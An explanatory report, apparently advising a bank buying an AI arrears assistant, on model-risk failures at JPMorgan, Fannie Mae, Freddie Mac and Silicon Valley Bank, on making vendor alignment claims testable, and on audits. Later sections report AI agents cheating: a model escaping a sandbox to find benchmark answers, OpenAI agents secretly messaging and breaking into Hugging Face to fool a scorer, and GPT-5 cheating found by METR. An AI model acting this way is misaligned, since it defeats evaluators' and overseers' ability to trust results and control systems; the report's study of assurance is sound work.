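Stale parameters can make a formula understate risk. The earlier formula calculates the logarithm of the odds of default, and its constant, a, reflects everything about borrowers that the other terms leave out, including whether anyone checked their income. Suppose the formula gives a certain kind of loan a 2% chance of default, and lenders then stop checking incomes, which triples the odds. This raises the correct value of a by ln 3, or about 1.1, and the true chance of default to about 5.8%. A supervisor that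 keeps the old value will still calculate 2%, even if it enters the details of each loan correctly.

The other fault was the assumed fall in house prices, which *The failure of supervisory stress testing* calls "insufficiently dire". Frame and colleagues found that each fault led to a serious underestimate of credit losses and of the capital the companies needed. In the actual downturn, house prices fell nationally by about a quarter on the Case-Shiller index. OFHEO still classed both companies as adequately capitalized in the spring of 2008. That September the government took control of them, and by 2012 the Treasury had put in about $187 billion to keep them solvent. The companies later paid the Treasury more than that in dividends, so the $187 billion reflects their capital shortfall rather than taxpayers' final loss.

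OFHEO had published the test's equations and parameters in a regulation, where any economist could read them, so lack of access cannot explain the failure. An earlier version of the study, *Supervisory Stress Tests, Model Risk, and Model Disclosure* (2013), describes the test as "complex and fully disclosed". Publication even made the test harder to correct, because changing a parameter meant amending the regulation after a public comment period, in which the companies could object to holding more capital. OFHEO also depended on Congress for its yearly budget, and both companies were famous for their lobbying.

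OFHEO had the expertise to estimate the parameters and could have re-estimated them with newer loans, but it had no independent challenger. It designed the test, ran it and judged whether it still worked. The companies understood the model as well as anyone, but they benefited from a lenient test. Academics could criticize the test, but they had neither the companies' complete loan records nor the power to change a regulation.

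The mild house-price scenario is weaker evidence of a failure to challenge the model than the frozen parameters are. Congress had told OFHEO to base the test on the worst credit losses that any region had suffered, so the agency could not have used a much harsher scenario. Many independent experts also thought a large nationwide fall was very unlikely, and a reviewer who agreed would probably have approved the scenario. Spotting the problem with the frozen parameters required no such foresight, because by 2007 defaults on recent loans already showed that the old estimates were too low.

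### Silicon Valley Bank's deposit assumption

Silicon Valley Bank took deposits mainly from technology start-ups and their investors. Its assets tripled to more than $200 billion between the end of 2019 and the end of 2021, and it put much of the money into long-dated government and mortgage bonds. When interest rates rose in 2022, those bonds lost value.

The bank measured this risk with a model of the economic value of equity (EVE), which is the present value of everything the bank owns minus the present value of everything it owes. A simplified version of the calculation is:

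change in EVE ≈ −(D_A × A − D_L × L) × Δr

A is the value of the assets, L is the value of the deposits and other debts, and Δr is the rise in interest rates. D_A and D_L are the durations of A and L, which measure in years how strongly each value responds to a change in rates. A bond's duration follows from its terms. Customers can withdraw money from a current account at any time, so its duration depends on how long the bank assumes they will leave their money there. Deposits that stay for years at a low interest rate become more valuable to the bank when rates rise, which offsets part of the loss on its bonds.

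An imaginary bank has $200 billion of assets, $185 billion of deposits and $15 billion of equity. Its assets have a duration of 4 years, and it assumes its deposits have a duration of 1.5 years. If rates rise by two percentage points, the formula gives a loss of about $10.5 billion, more than two-thirds of the equity. If the bank instead assumes 3 years for deposits, the calculated loss falls to $4.9 billion, although its bonds and deposits haven't changed.

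Silicon Valley Bank did much the same in April 2022. The Federal Reserve's April 2023 review of the failure, led by Vice Chair for Supervision Michael Barr, found that the bank had repeatedly broken its own limit on EVE since 2017. Management lengthened the assumed life of the deposits, based on a consultant's study and its own analysis, instead of selling bonds or buying protection against higher rates. The review called the change poorly supported. The bank had little history for its newest deposits, its customers were unusual, and rising rates generally give people more reason to move their money.

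On March 8, 2023, the bank announced that it had sold bonds at a loss of $1.8 billion and needed new capital. The model had treated the bank's deposits as long-lasting, but customers withdrew $42 billion the next day and asked for about $100 billion more the day after, when regulators closed the bank. The FDIC first estimated the cost to its insurance fund at about $20 billion.

Both the bank's own staff and its supervisors could have objected in 2022. The bank effectively had no chief risk officer for much of that year. Federal Reserve examiners had noted weaknesses in its handling of interest-rate risk in 2020, 2021 and 2022, but they did not issue a formal finding about its interest-rate model until November 2022. They were planning to lower its rating for that risk when the bank failed. By then it had 31 open supervisory findings of various kinds, about three times as many as similar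 banks.

When it announced the results, the Federal Reserve (2023) blamed the bank's board and management first, then its own supervisors. It said the supervisors had not fully appreciated how vulnerable the bank was becoming and had not done enough to make it fix the problems they found. The review also blamed looser rules for banks of that size and a change in supervisory culture that had led staff to feel they needed more evidence before acting.

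Here too, an institution was reviewing itself, and Barr had his own views on how strict the rules should be. He said the review took "an unflinching look" at the causes, according to Semafor's *Fed says it shares blame for Silicon Valley Bank’s collapse*. The Government Accountability Office, which is independent of the Federal Reserve, also concluded in April 2023 that supervisors had seen the risks but had been too slow to escalate them. Its agreement makes the review's central finding easier to trust than its argument about looser rules, which Barr's critics disputed.

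Standing was the condition most clearly missing. The Federal Reserve had ample legal power to make the bank cut its risk, but its examiners lacked confidence that their superiors would back them if they used it early. Expertise was also short, since some supervisors underestimated the danger, but more expertise would not have helped much if it had only led to a 32nd finding that nobody enforced.

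### How much access helped

In these failures, insiders could see inside the model, but much of the evidence they needed was in its results. The usual complaint about foundation models is that buyers cannot see inside them.

| Case | Warning in the results | Fault inside the model |
|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan | VaR halved although the CIO had not sold its positions | A formula divided by a sum instead of an average |
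| Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac | The test usually required less capital than a simple fixed ratio, even as lending standards fell | Parameters came from older loans |
| Silicon Valley Bank | Calculated interest-rate risk fell although the bank had not cut its holdings to reduce it | Deposits had a longer assumed life |

Someone with only the results could have asked why reported risk had fallen when the portfolio had not changed. Hedge funds did notice the CIO's huge trades moving the market, and reporters wrote about them in April 2012, a month before the bank admitted to large losses. Silicon Valley Bank's public accounts showed at the end of 2022 that the bonds it planned to hold until they matured had lost about $15 billion in value.

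The same question is useful to the buyer of a language model. Suppose that the vendor of the arrears assistant reported 97% compliance with the bank's policy last year and reports 99.5% for its new version. The model may have improved, or the vendor may have made the test or the scoring easier. The bank can ask for four figures:

| | Old test | New test |
|---|---|---|
| Old version | 97% | ? |
| New version | ? | 99.5% |

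If the old version also scores 99.5% on the new test, the test has changed and the score is not evidence that the model has improved. To check this, the bank needs the old version, both sets of test conversations and both sets of scoring rules, but not the weights. JPMorgan's validators could have made the same kind of comparison by running both VaR models on the same positions for several months and asking the CIO to explain the gap.

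Access was most useful for finding out what had gone wrong. JPMorgan's task force could trace part of the fall in VaR to a particular formula because it had the spreadsheets. With only the results, it would have known that the figure was suspicious but not why, and the CIO could have repeated its argument that the old model was too cautious. A bank that raises a similar doubt with an AI vendor may get a similar answer and be unable to disprove it.

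These cases are also a biased sample, because official inquiries follow disasters. Validators may have caught thousands of errors, such as wrong formulas, that were corrected without an inquiry. The three cases therefore cannot show that access is of little use, or how often independent challenge succeeds. They do show that experts with full access can leave a serious fault in place when the people checking the model are under pressure from those who benefit from it, are judging their own work, or cannot count on support from their superiors.

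For the arrears assistant, the bank's own organization is therefore a concern even before the bank asks the vendor for anything. If the validator reports to the executive who promised the board a March launch, the arrangement resembles the one at the CIO, and having a copy of the weights would not change that. How a bank can give its validators real authority is a matter for the decision stage.

### Where the comparison with language models fails

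VaR and the vendor's 99.5% are both claims about how often something bad should happen, but they differ greatly in how the bank finds out they are wrong.

A trading desk calculates its gains and losses every day, so a validator can check VaR mostly by counting the days when losses exceed it. A quarter has about 63 trading days, and losses should exceed an accurate 95% VaR on about three of them. If the model has halved σ, and the bell curve holds, losses will exceed the reported VaR on about 21% of days, or 13 days in the quarter. A validator who counts 13 such days instead of three has strong evidence against the model, even without examining the model itself.

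Supervisors use this method because they do not fully trust banks' own figures. According to *Strategic under reporting of bank risk*, the OCC counts each quarter the days on which a bank's losses exceeded its reported VaR, and banks with too many such days over the past four quarters face a penalty. The study found that when a bank's capital fell, its losses exceeded its reported VaR more often in the following quarter. Banks seem to have underreported risk most when they could least afford to hold more capital against it. The researchers could detect this from outside the banks because trading losses are recorded.

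The accuracy of the record depends on the prices in it. The Senate subcommittee found that the CIO's traders had valued their positions too favorably in early 2012, which hid part of their losses. JPMorgan later cut its reported profit for the first quarter by $459 million. A count of bad days during that period would have understated the problem. But the firms on the other side of these trades disputed the prices, and the contracts would eventually pay out an amount that no trader could choose.

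The arrears assistant leaves no such record, so unless somebody reads its conversations, the bank learns about violations mainly through complaints. If N is the number of conversations in a month, q is the failure rate (the share that break the policy) and k is the share of violations that lead to a complaint, then

expected complaints = N × q × k

The bank knows how many conversations it handles and how many complaints it receives, but not what share of violations lead to complaints. Suppose it receives five complaints from 10,000 conversations. That fits the vendor's claimed failure rate of 0.5% if one violation in ten leads to a complaint (10,000 × 0.005 × 0.1 = 5). It fits a failure rate of 2% equally well if one violation in 40 leads to a complaint. Collecting complaints for another year would make the average more precise but would not separate the failure rate from the share of violations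 that lead to complaints. With daily trading losses, the bank observes nearly every failure as long as positions are priced honestly.

Some failures have a k of almost zero. If the assistant leaves out one of the six options the policy allows, the borrower probably won't know it existed. She may sell her house when she could have extended the loan, and neither she nor the bank will connect the sale with a conversation in which every sentence was true. If the assistant doesn't pass a borrower in distress to a trained colleague, that borrower may be the least likely to complain.

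Whether a failure becomes public often depends on luck and persistence. In 2022 Air Canada's website chatbot told a customer, Jake Moffatt, that he could apply for a reduced bereavement fare after his trip, which the airline's policy did not allow. Moffatt kept a screenshot. When the airline refused his claim, he took it to a tribunal in British Columbia, which in 2024 ordered the airline to pay him about 800 Canadian dollars. Other customers may have received similar advice and accepted the refusal, but the tribunal's decision could not establish how often the chatbot gave that answer.

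Financial feedback often comes too late to be useful, which limits this contrast. JPMorgan abandoned its new VaR model after just over three months, but by then it had already built up the positions that caused most of the loss. Silicon Valley Bank failed eleven months after it changed its deposit assumption. A model of rare disasters can also look accurate for years because no disaster has occurred. OFHEO's test ran for six years because rising house prices hid its weakness, as MLex's *US stress tests of Fannie, Freddie 'spectacular failure,' Fed finds* noted. While prices rise, a borrower who cannot pay can usually sell the house for more than the loan.

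The bank can deliberately test how its assistant handles rare and dangerous situations, whereas OFHEO could not cause a housing crash to test its equations, and a trading desk has to wait for such situations to occur in the market. For example, the bank can write 500 messages from imaginary borrowers who have lost their jobs or just been bereaved, and see in an afternoon how the assistant replies. These tests do not show how often such situations arise among real borrowers, but they can expose a serious fault before it harms anyone.

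Errors are also easier to find by looking inside a financial model than inside a language model. The wrong formula at JPMorgan was in a spreadsheet cell, and the deposit assumption was a specific number that an examiner could question. A language model's weights have no labeled entry showing what the model will promise borrowers. The buyer of a foundation model therefore loses less by not seeing inside it than JPMorgan's validators would have lost, though the developer can still run tests on the weights that the buyer cannot.

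A large financial loss also forces a bank to respond, while poor conduct may not. After losing $6.2 billion, JPMorgan had to explain itself to shareholders, regulators and the Senate, and the head of the CIO left within days of the first announcement. When the arrears assistant misleads a borrower, the borrower bears most of the immediate cost. The bank's monthly results might even look slightly better, because an assistant that rarely refers borrowers to trained staff is cheaper to run.

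## Restating a claim so that a test could refute it

No daily record will show the bank how often its assistant breaks the policy, so the bank has to run a test, and it must first decide what result would refute the vendor's claim. The 99.5% figure is too vague to settle this. If the bank found 80 bad replies in 10,000 conversations, the vendor could answer that it never expected so many bereaved customers, that the bank had changed the prompt, or that "we'll sort something out" is not a promise. Any of these answers might be fair. The bank can avoid most of the argument by settling such points in writing before anyone runs the test.

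### Four kinds of claim

Alignment claims mostly fall into four kinds, and good evidence for one kind can be worthless for another.

| Kind | Example | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate | The model breaks the policy in under 0.5% of conversations | A count of failures in a fair sample | Clearly more failures than the rate allows |
| Absence | The model has no hidden aims | Thorough searches that found nothing | One confirmed example |
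| Process | Experts spent 500 hours red-teaming the model | Work records, or a report from someone who inspected them | Records that contradict the claim |
| Intention | The developer wants the model to accept shutdown | A policy in force, and proof that training used it | Decisions by the developer that ignore the policy |

A buyer with black-box access can directly test a claim about how often a model does something. Testing can also refute a claim that the model never does something, but it can't prove that claim. If a model steered borrowers away from a rival lender only when they mentioned that lender by name, 10,000 test conversations that never named it would show no steering. When a vendor claims that a behavior is absent, the buyer should therefore ask who searched for it, with what access, and whether their methods would have found it. A claim about the vendor's process, such as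 500 hours of red-teaming by experts, can be true whether the experts found no faults or 40, so it doesn't show how the model behaves.

Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct states an intention. *Microsoft floats rules for its AI models as industry weighs slowdown* (Bishop, 2026) reported that the draft would bar the company's in-house models from resisting shutdown or hiding their reasoning. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training when it published it in September 2026. *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026) reported that the 37 pages are supposed to guide development in 2027 and beyond. The draft therefore described no existing model's behavior. If a customer had tested MAI-Thinking-1, one of the models on Microsoft AI's site, that month and found that it ignored an order to stop, the result would not have contradicted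 the draft.

A buyer can still use such a document as a list of things to test. The claim "accepts shutdown" could become "takes no further action after an order to stop, in at least 99.9% of trials". That test would be useful for an agent that spends hours moving money between accounts, but it matters much less for the arrears assistant, which acts only when the bank's software sends it a message. The bank can stop the assistant by not sending any messages.

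In October 2026 the Chinese lab Moonshot made a process claim and published figures on its effect. Before releasing the weights of its model Kimi K3.1 Pro for anyone to download, the lab removed cyber-related data from the training text and reinforcement-learning tasks to limit misuse, according to *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model As Fears Grow* (2026). *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) describes how Moonshot measured the result. The model received the source code of a program such as the Linux kernel, a short hint about a recently disclosed flaw, and the finished program. It then had three attempts to make the program run code of the model's choosing. A version trained without the data removal solved 90.5% of the tasks, and the released version solved 81%.

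Moonshot did cut the model's hacking skill compared with what it would have been without the data removal. But Constantin (2026) reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that the previous model, Kimi K3, had solved only 33.3% of the tasks, so a customer who upgraded from K3 got a model that was far better at hacking. Maier calls the effect of the data removal "more modest than the framing suggests", which seems right, although the effect can also sound dramatic when described as a doubling of the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%.

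Moonshot deserves credit for training two versions that differ only in the data removal, which is the right way to find out what the removal did. Few developers publish such comparisons. A buyer cannot repeat this one, because Moonshot released only the filtered version. The claim that the removal "cut its hacking skill" is also nearly impossible to refute, since a fall to 89% would have satisfied it too. Moonshot's further claim, that K3.1 Pro remains behind closed models that have been public for at least three months, is easier to refute, because anyone could test it by giving K3.1 Pro and those models the same tasks.

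### Rewriting the vendor's sentence

The bank can turn "stays within the bank's written policy" into a testable claim in six steps.

1. Name the population of uses, meaning the full set of conversations that the rate describes. Here it is the conversations that borrowers with at least one missed payment start on the bank's website. If the vendor's test set included many questions about opening hours, its failure rate would look better without any improvement in the model.

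2. Fix the configuration. Maier notes that Moonshot ran Kimi at maximum reasoning effort, the setting at which a model does the most written working before it answers, and mostly inside Claude Code, Anthropic's software for running coding agents. A customer who chose a cheaper setting would be using something that Moonshot's scores do not describe. The bank should list every part of its own configuration, including the current text of the arrears policy.

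3. Define a failure so that two reviewers will usually agree on it. For the bank, a failure is a promise of relief that the policy does not offer. "You can skip May's payment" is a failure if the policy has no such option. "We can usually work something out" needs a ruling in advance. The definition also needs a unit. If each reply had an independent 0.5% chance of containing a bad promise, a conversation with eight replies would have a 3.9% chance (1 − 0.995⁸).

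4. Set the threshold before seeing any results. The bank takes the vendor's own figure, 0.5% of conversations. On one coding benchmark, according to Maier, Moonshot reported passes and failures against a cutoff that it had chosen itself, instead of the raw score.

5. Choose a confidence level. At 95%, the test must be strict enough that a model with a true failure rate of 0.5% or more would pass no more than 5% of the time. This does not mean that a model that passes has a 95% chance of being good.

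6. Write down the result that would refute the claim. In a random sample of 2,000 conversations, a model that fails at exactly 0.5% would produce ten failures on average. Sixteen or more would refute the claim, because a model with a failure rate of 0.5% or less would do that badly less than 5% of the time. Four or fewer would support it with 95% confidence.

The bank can now send the vendor a claim that both sides can check:

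*When borrowers in arrears start conversations on the bank's website, the assistant, in the listed configuration, promises relief that the policy does not offer in fewer than 0.5% of conversations. In a random sample of 2,000, 16 or more failures refute this, and four or fewer support it with 95% confidence.*

A result between 5 and 15 failures is inconclusive, and that range includes the 10 failures expected at the promised rate. A larger sample would narrow the range of inconclusive failure rates, but the bank should still decide in advance how to treat an inconclusive result. Because the vendor made the claim, the sensible default is to treat it as unproven. The bank should also hear any objections the vendor has to the wording before running the test, since the vendor may have a good reason, such as a prompt it never tested.

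The new claim is narrower than the old one because it omits the policy's requirement that the assistant pass a customer in distress to a trained colleague. That duty needs a separate claim, tested only on conversations where it applies. Suppose 40 of the month's 10,000 conversations involve a borrower in distress. An assistant that never passed these borrowers on would fail in only 0.4% of all conversations, and a vendor could truthfully advertise 99.6% compliance. The bank should count these failures as a share of the 40.

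### How strict to be

The bank took 0.5% from the sales document, but it should also work out what failure rate it can accept. Trained staff make bad promises too. If q_staff is their failure rate, s is what the assistant saves per conversation, and h is the average harm from one bad promise, then using the assistant does more good than harm as long as its failure rate stays below

q_max = q_staff + s / h

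Suppose staff fail in 0.3% of conversations, the assistant saves $4 per conversation, and a bad promise does $2,000 of harm. Then q_max is 0.3% + 0.2%, or 0.5%. If the harm is $40,000, because some borrowers act on the promise and lose their homes, q_max falls to 0.31%. The savings then justify almost no failures beyond the staff's own rate.

The formula is only as accurate as the estimate of h. A bank that counted only its own losses would set the threshold too high, because borrowers bear much of the harm. The law may also forbid some failures regardless of any savings. The staff failure rate is easier to estimate than h, since reviewers can apply the same definition of failure to old transcripts. Many organizations have never measured this rate, and some will find that their staff fail more often than the vendor claims its model does.

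The threshold is how much failure the bank will tolerate, and rigor is how sure it wants to be that the model stays below that level. These are separate choices, because 99% confidence that the failure rate is under 2% doesn't help a bank that can accept only 0.5%. The OCC's principle that controls should grow with the consequences of failure is also a reasonable guide to rigor. For a model that suggests subject lines for staff emails, the vendor's figures and an afternoon of trying it out may be enough. The arrears assistant needs the bank's own test, using its own borrowers' messages and independent reviewers.

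A 95% confidence level is a convention, and it lets through up to one in 20 models that sit right at the threshold. The bank can accept that risk if it reads live conversations every week and can correct a bad promise before the borrower relies on it. If the assistant could change payment dates or start foreclosure paperwork by itself, 99% would be easier to defend, though it would require a larger test or reject more good models. But if a hidden aim could lead to disaster, testing another 10,000 ordinary conversations would add little, and the bank would be safer removing the permission that makes the disaster possible.

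### Figures that answer another question

A vendor may respond to a carefully worded claim with an accurate number that measures something else. Moonshot reported that the rate of false claims fell to 8.3% on its hallucination test. Maier notes that Moonshot warned that the prompts were deliberately difficult and that the figures are not everyday error rates.

Two tests can also report very different "hallucination rates" for the same model. The older K3 had a rate of 23.4% on Moonshot's test, but The Decoder, a technology news site, reported a rate of 51% on a test by Artificial Analysis, an independent firm. Moonshot counted false statements as a share of all the statements K3 made. Artificial Analysis counts wrong answers as a share of the questions a model did not answer correctly, including those it declined to answer. Neither rate shows how often the arrears assistant would invent a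 payment holiday, because that depends on how it treats the policy in its prompt, not on how many facts it knows.

A benchmark may even fail to measure what its name suggests, because a model might look up the answers instead of working them out. Constantin writes that in August 2026, K3 escaped from a test sandbox, an environment meant to be isolated, and looked for a benchmark's answers online.

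A different problem is that combined scores and averages can improve while something the buyer cares about gets worse. In the Artificial Analysis test, K3 scored +18 overall, up from its predecessor's +6, but its hallucination rate also rose, from 39% to 51%. Per 100 questions, K3 gave about 13 more right answers and one or two more wrong ones, and it declined to answer far less often. That is progress in a quiz, but a bank that would much rather have the model refer a hard question to staff than guess might not think so.

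An average can also hide a group of customers whom the model treats badly:

| Borrowers | Conversations a month | Failure rate | Bad promises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recently bereaved | 500 | 6% | 30 |
| Everyone else | 9,500 | 0.2% | 19 |
| All | 10,000 | 0.49% | 49 |

The assistant in this example meets the 0.5% threshold, although it misleads roughly one in 17 bereaved borrowers. To catch this, the bank has to decide before the test which groups to check, set a threshold for each, and include enough conversations from each group to judge. It should choose only a few groups, those with the most to lose from a bad answer. With 20 independent checks, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm would be about 64%.

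Vendors also often compare a new model with their own older one. In the launch post on its Kimi site, Moonshot reports a score of 61.2% for K3.1 Pro on an internal coding benchmark, against 55.95% for K3. The improvement may be real, but it is little help to a customer choosing between K3.1 Pro and another company's model. The choice of comparison can even reverse the conclusion. On Moonshot's hacking test, K3.1 Pro, at 81%, looks safer than its own unfiltered version and DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash (85.7%), but much more dangerous than K3.

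The bank should compare the assistant with its real alternatives, such as its trained staff, and insist on seeing the absolute rate of bad promises. A vendor that had cut bad promises from 3% of conversations to 1% could advertise a two-thirds reduction, but the bank would still have 100 bad promises a month, twice what its threshold allows.

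## Judging outside audits, certificates and benchmark ratings

Before paying for its own test of the arrears assistant, the bank should find out whether someone else has already done part of the testing. If it asks the vendor for outside evidence, it may receive a certificate for the vendor's management system, another for its AI agent, a safety grade for the underlying model, and a link to an investigation of the model's developer. All four can be genuine and still contain no evidence of how often the assistant promises relief that the policy does not offer.

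To value such a document, the bank can ask how likely the vendor would be to have it if the claim were false. Bayes' rule gives the effect on the bank's opinion:

odds after = odds before × P(document if claim is true) / P(document if claim is false)

Suppose the bank starts at even odds that the assistant fails in fewer than 0.5% of conversations, and that 95% of vendors with good assistants and 90% of vendors with bad ones could get the management certificate (both percentages are invented). The ratio is 1.06, so the certificate raises the probability from 50% to about 51%. Any document that good and bad vendors obtain about equally often will change the odds just as little. Four or fewer failures in a random sample of 2,000 conversations would be much stronger evidence. A model with a failure rate of 0.1% would do that well about 95% of the time, and a model at 0.5% only about 3% of the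 time. The ratio is roughly 32, which would raise 50% to 97% if those were the only two possibilities.

### Five questions for any report

1. Which system did the testers examine? Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, warn of "abstraction errors", in which auditors are right about the part they examined but wrong about the whole. A developer might submit its best-controlled product while customers use a version with weaker filters. A grade for the original model would likewise not describe the vendor's fine-tuned version.

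2. Which claim does the result support? The bank should put the result next to the claim it has agreed with the vendor. A finding that a model gives little help with cyberattacks has no bearing on payment holidays.

3. What access did the testers have? If they could switch off filters or read the model's written reasoning, they may have found faults that no customer could find. If they had only a customer's access, the bank could repeat their work.

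4. Who chose the tests? A vendor that picks the questions can pick easy ones, and a vendor that knows them in advance can train on them.

5. What did the company or the testers withhold? Redactions, excluded dates and topics outside the agreed scope all matter, as do test runs that nobody reported.

The order saves work, because the first two questions take minutes to answer and may dispose of most of what the vendor sent.

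### The proposed levels of assurance

Assurance is evidence that a third party produces about a system or its maker for others to rely on. In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to describe how much confidence an audit of a leading AI developer can justify. The auditors would use non-public information to verify the developer's safety and security claims, and would compare its practices with relevant standards.

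| Level of confidence | Duration | Main access | What auditors could still miss | Rough cost | Readiness, as of January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | API access to several versions, written reasoning, filters that auditors can switch off, some internal documents | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 | Available |
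| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Partial view of the model's internals, samples of training and test logs, staff interviews | Problems in areas they did not sample; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Weights, training data, all relevant staff and decisions | Deception that defeats the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
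| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | All of the above, plus hardware checks and unannounced inspections | Evasion methods that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

The levels describe how thoroughly the auditors checked, so a high level doesn't mean the company did well. An auditor could conclude with high assurance that a developer's safeguards are poor.

AAL-1 auditors take most of what the company tells them at face value. As an example of a finding at that level, the proposal describes a three-week evaluation through the API that found no evidence that a system can reliably assist with novel cyberattacks. AAL-2 would be more useful to a buyer who suspects that a vendor has published only the best of six results, because auditors would rerun a sample of the company's own tests. They would also check that the model they examined is the one customers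 receive, but they would still assume that the company is not actively deceiving them.

Brundage and many of his co-authors on the proposal would gain if more companies bought audits. He works at AVERI, which promotes them, and several co-authors work for organizations that sell or carry out assessments. But they also describe the assessments of 2025, including their colleagues', as shallow and rushed. That criticism is easier to believe because it goes against their employers' interests. They say the best outside work had only just reached AAL-1, and they name METR's review of a risk report by Anthropic as one of the first examples.

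### What outside evaluators examine

A small number of organizations do most of this work. METR is a nonprofit that studies whether AI systems could cause catastrophic harm, and Apollo Research tests mainly for deception. Two government bodies, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and America's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), have tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic before release. Brundage and colleagues estimate that such organizations have only a few hundred full-time specialists.

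When developers share non-public information, the evaluators focus on biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber risks, and on deception. Much of the testing measures capability, meaning what a model can do. So do most of the automated tests in the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026), guidance from an international network of government institutes. But the bank's claim is about what a model tends to do. A model that can write a convincing fraudulent letter may refuse to write one, and a model that understands the arrears policy may still give way to a borrower who pleads.

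Developers control most of the terms of outside audits. They take part voluntarily, under confidential contracts that vary by job, and rarely give evaluators more than a few weeks. Most evaluators get the same black-box access as any customer. The deepest access that Brundage and colleagues knew of at the start of 2026 included the model's written reasoning, versions with fewer safeguards, a few internal documents and one staff interview. Companies often declined to rule out training on the evaluators' questions. Evaluators also faced tight limits on how many questions they could send, and some developers changed the model during a test, which made the earlier results useless.

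Even an evaluator with privileged access relies partly on the developer's word. METR reported in its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) that it had given OpenAI an "assurance checklist" during its assessment of GPT-5, and that OpenAI's answers made METR more confident that its own results were not misleading. METR also used AI to review GPT-5's reasoning, and this review exposed many cases of cheating. The review is stronger evidence than the checklist because METR saw the cheating for itself.

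Buyers see some of the results of outside testing. Developers usually summarize them in system cards, often with little detail about the method. Google DeepMind typically does not name its outside testers. METR and a few others publish their own accounts, and AISI publishes more than most governments do. In October 2026, METR also reported gaps in how OpenAI monitored its own internal agents. If a system card has only one sentence about external testing, the bank should ask the vendor for the full report.

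This work is most useful for checking claims that something is absent, such as hidden aims in the model, because the bank lacks the access and specialists to investigate such claims properly. It will not show the bank how the assistant handles a missed payment.

### METR's investigation of OpenAI's agents

In July 2026 a large group of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while taking a hacking test called ExploitGym. OpenAI then allowed two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, to investigate. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes their findings and, in unusual detail, the terms on which they worked.

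OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined the attack. Their main purpose seems to have been to learn how the test's automated scorer worked so they could fool it. At least 30% of the test's targets were impossible to break into in the permitted way, which pushed agents toward cheating.

Around 95% of the agents were copies of a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. The other 5% were GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers can buy, but OpenAI had switched off its cyber filters for the test. If the bank's vendor had built the arrears assistant on Sol, the report would be a good reason to limit the assistant's tools, but it would not help the bank estimate how often the assistant makes a bad promise.

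The investigators agreed with OpenAI on seven questions, including one OpenAI had added. The agreement excluded whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, how training had produced the behavior, and whether OpenAI's safeguards and planned repairs were adequate. OpenAI also chose the period to be examined, June 26 to July 13, and nearly all the evidence came from July 7 or later. Agents had been using unauthorized message boards during training since May, and their intrusion into OpenAI's own systems continued after July 13, but the investigation covered neither.

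The access was good within those limits. OpenAI provided more than a thousand unredacted transcripts with the agents' raw written reasoning, and nine of its researchers answered questions in some depth. The investigators could not question the main model, which OpenAI said it had also closed to its own researchers. They also could not search OpenAI's systems themselves and had to ask the company for data.

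This made the choice of data important. On their first two visits, the investigators worked from about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of intrusion. After finding the limits of that set, they asked for more, and on the third visit they received 1,196 transcripts from a simple search for agents that had used the message board. Each new batch of data led them to revise the report substantially. To check for gaps, they drew 100 messages at random and looked for the agent that had written each one. They concluded that their transcripts came from the agents responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. Buyers should look for a similar check in any report that relies on data from the company under examination.

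OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the work. It removed some details of how the main model was trained and used. The investigators said that no unmarked redaction was important to their conclusions. The investigators also changed the report's emphasis and tone in places after comments from OpenAI.

Three people could not read the transcripts in six days on site, since many ran to millions of words or word fragments. They used GPT-5.6 Sol for most of the reading, with about $400,000 in free credits from OpenAI. Sol had taken part in the incident, and Wijk and colleagues found that it often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reviewing. They saw no sign that it lied to them, but were not confident they would have noticed.

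The report also appeared on the forum LessWrong as *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, and readers there disagreed about its worth. One argued that it "cannot be called an independent report in any sense", because OpenAI could edit it and could refuse access next time. Another thought it "much better than just having a first party report". The second view is more persuasive on the seven questions, since the answers embarrassed OpenAI and the investigators published them along with the terms. The first reader's objection is stronger on the topics that OpenAI kept out of scope, where outsiders still have little except the company's word.

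OpenAI published its own 37-page account on the same day as the 91-page analysis by Wijk and colleagues, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says that work by METR and Redwood informed the company's analysis, and that the security firm CrowdStrike helped validate key findings. But Wijk and colleagues had not seen OpenAI's report before publication and did not check its claims. A vendor would therefore be wrong to cite METR's involvement as support for everything OpenAI wrote about the incident.

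The investigation is hard to place on the scale of assurance levels. The transcripts and interviews went deeper than most outside evaluations, but it lasted six days, which is shorter than even an AAL-1 audit, and the investigators did not set out to judge OpenAI as a whole.

### Certificates and ratings on offer

Evaluators such as METR mostly examine the largest developers. A smaller vendor is more likely to offer the bank a certificate. The most established kind is for ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for AI management systems, which are the policies, responsibilities and records through which an organization manages its use of AI.

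The Cloud Security Alliance's *What to Expect in the ISO 42001 Certification Process* describes a two-stage audit. The certifier first reviews the documents and design of the management system, then examines whether it works in practice. The certificate lasts three years and requires an annual audit. As with most such certificates, the company seeking it pays the certifier. The auditors do not measure how often a model breaks a bank's policy, and the vendor could replace the model several times before the certificate expires.

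The certificate can still help the bank judge whether the vendor is likely to record complaints and manage changes properly. The bank should read the scope statement first, because the vendor decides which AI systems to include and whether it counts as their producer, provider or user. A valid certificate could leave out the arrears assistant.

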